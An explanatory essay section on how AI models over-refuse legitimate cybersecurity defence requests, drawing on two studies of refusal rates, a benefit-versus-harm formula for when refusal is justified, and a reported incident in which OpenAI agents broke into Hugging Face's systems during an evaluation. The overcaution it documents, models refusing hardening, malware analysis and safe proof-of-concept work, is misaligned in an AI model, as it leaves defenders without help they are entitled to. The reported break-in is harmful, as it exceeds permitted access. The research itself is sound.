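Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often three models from 2024 refused legitimate requests. They used 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which teams of American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers counted vague, generic advice as a refusal.

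The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to attack), 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, and none about reading activity logs.

Individual words only partly explained the refusals. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models had refused, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on sensitive words and statements of authorisation scored only 0.572, while those based on a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that were close in meaning to harmful ones, and much of a defender's work resembles an attacker's in this way.

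Models refused 21.8% of requests when told that the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% without such a statement. Students might have mentioned their authority mainly when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues also tried the same tasks with the statements removed. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because they describe rewording requests that the models had already refused, and a model can answer on a second try what it refused on the first.

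The refusal rate reached 50% when a request contained both sensitive words and a statement of authorisation. But the published percentages imply that only about ten exchanges contained both, so this figure is very uncertain.

Such statements deserve little weight because anyone can type them, but there is less reason to count them against the user. Real evidence of authorisation has to come from outside the conversation, for example from a verified account. Anthropic says it now considers "a range of account trust signals" when refining its safeguards.

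### Refusals by phase in *CyberDualEval*

Saebo and colleagues tested ten newer models on 430 known flaws, with three separate requests for each. In the analysis phase, the model had to find and explain a flaw in source code. In the proof-of-concept phase, it received a description of the flaw and had to demonstrate it. In the exploit phase, it had to use the flaw for an attack, such as obtaining private information. Security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring someone to a usable attack. The researchers counted every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. They treated the 157 proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe and the 273 rated 3 or 4 as risky.

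Five of the seven closed models (those whose weights are not public) refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. They differed only in how often they refused requests for analysis. GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the 430 analysis requests. Judging by the published rates, GPT-5.6 Sol refused about a quarter and Opus 5.5 almost half.

The other two closed models answered some proof-of-concept requests but were bad at judging the risk. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safer requests and 13% of the riskier ones, while Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safer ones and only 76% of the riskier ones. On a smaller set of 50 flaws, GPT-5.6 Terra refused no requests for analysis, 13 for proofs of concept and 31 for exploits. Three open-weight models each refused at most ten of all 1,290 requests.

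A rule that allowed every request for analysis and refused everything else would have handled 73% of the safe requests and all of the risky ones correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the ten models, differed from this rule on only five requests. Current systems therefore seem to recognise the type of request much better than the risk of answering it.

Part of the difficulty lies in the task. Saebo and colleagues found that pairs of experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky only 82% of the time, so no classifier can match every expert's judgement.

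The result for Opus 5.5 is odd, because Anthropic's published rules allow it to scan source code for flaws, as the analysis phase required. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so the benchmark's files or instructions may have triggered them. The researchers ran each request only once and counted any switch to a weaker model as a refusal, although an ordinary user would still have received that model's answer. A developer who relied on the published rules might still have been surprised by how often the stronger model was unavailable.

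In *CyberDualEval*, 99.5% of refusals by the seven closed systems came from content filters or switches to weaker models, not from the models being tested. The high refusal rates are therefore evidence about the companies' policies and filters, and provide very little evidence about whether the models' own abilities are separate.

### Refusing when capabilities are inseparable

If a developer cannot separate two abilities, it might still do more good than harm by refusing some requests for them. A simplified comparison shows when. Let $p$ be the share of malicious people among those who send a certain request. Let $b$ be the benefit of an answer to a legitimate user, and $h$ the harm a malicious user could do with it, both compared with what they could achieve without it. This extra harm is the result of uplift, the help an attacker could not have got elsewhere. Answering is better on average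 if

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h.$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 senders is malicious, answering an honest sender produces 1 unit of benefit, and answering a malicious one produces 10,000 units of harm. The expected benefit per request is about 1 unit and the expected harm is 10, so the developer should refuse even though almost all senders are honest. If vetting reduces the malicious share to 1 in 100,000, the expected harm falls to 0.1 and the developer should answer. It should also answer if attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, so that answering a malicious sender adds only 10 units of harm.

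The formula doesn't depend on how a model stores its abilities. Separability is still valuable, because it would let a developer reduce $h$ for everyone without reducing $b$. When that isn't possible, switching to a weaker model can be better for legitimate users than refusing, since they lose only the difference between the two models' answers.

Anthropic used this kind of reasoning to defend its first biology blocks. It argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release for everyone by weeks or months. The argument is sound if the estimates are roughly right, but nobody knows $p$ or $h$ with any accuracy, and a company could justify blocking almost anything by assuming a large enough catastrophe.

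*CyberDualEval* offers a way to measure part of the uplift. Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to write exploits, with and without a working proof of concept. On the 27 tasks with the highest risk rating, the proof of concept raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 to 26 and MiMo's from 21 to 26. It would therefore help an attacker less if they already had MiMo, which did better without it.

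The main argument against refusing is that it hurts defenders more than attackers. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose tools without safeguards, while defenders often work for organisations that expect them to use models with safeguards. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

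Open-weight models also completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests that the researchers could check, more than any closed model, mostly because the closed models refused. For tasks like these, a refusal by a closed model may do little to stop an attacker, who could use an open-weight model instead.

However, the benchmark used known flaws, and attackers can already find public exploits for some of them. Refusing is easier to justify for work that only the best models can do, such as the hardest browser exploits in ExploitBench. A refusal policy based on uplift would therefore block those exploits but allow many of the low-risk proofs of concept that five of the closed models refused. The policy would also have to change as other models caught up.

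Defenders also argue that a tool that finds flaws in bulk should help them more than attackers, because they need to find and fix every serious flaw in a system, while an attacker may need only one. Anthropic agrees when the tool is used to find flaws and disclose them responsibly. The claim is less obviously true of exploits, since a programmer can often fix a flaw without one. But security teams use exploits to learn which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first, and a team under attack may not have time to apply for special access. Campbell and colleagues add that an automated defender might fail without anyone noticing, because it cannot rephrase a refused request as a person would.

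Supporters of refusals can reply that even a delay is useful. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. This justifies withholding an ability temporarily, provided enough defenders get access during the delay and use it to fix flaws. Once attackers have an equally good model, continuing to refuse mainly hurts the defenders who weren't given access.

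These arguments apply only while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to remove the harmful ability itself, and can keep the useful one only if the two can be separated.
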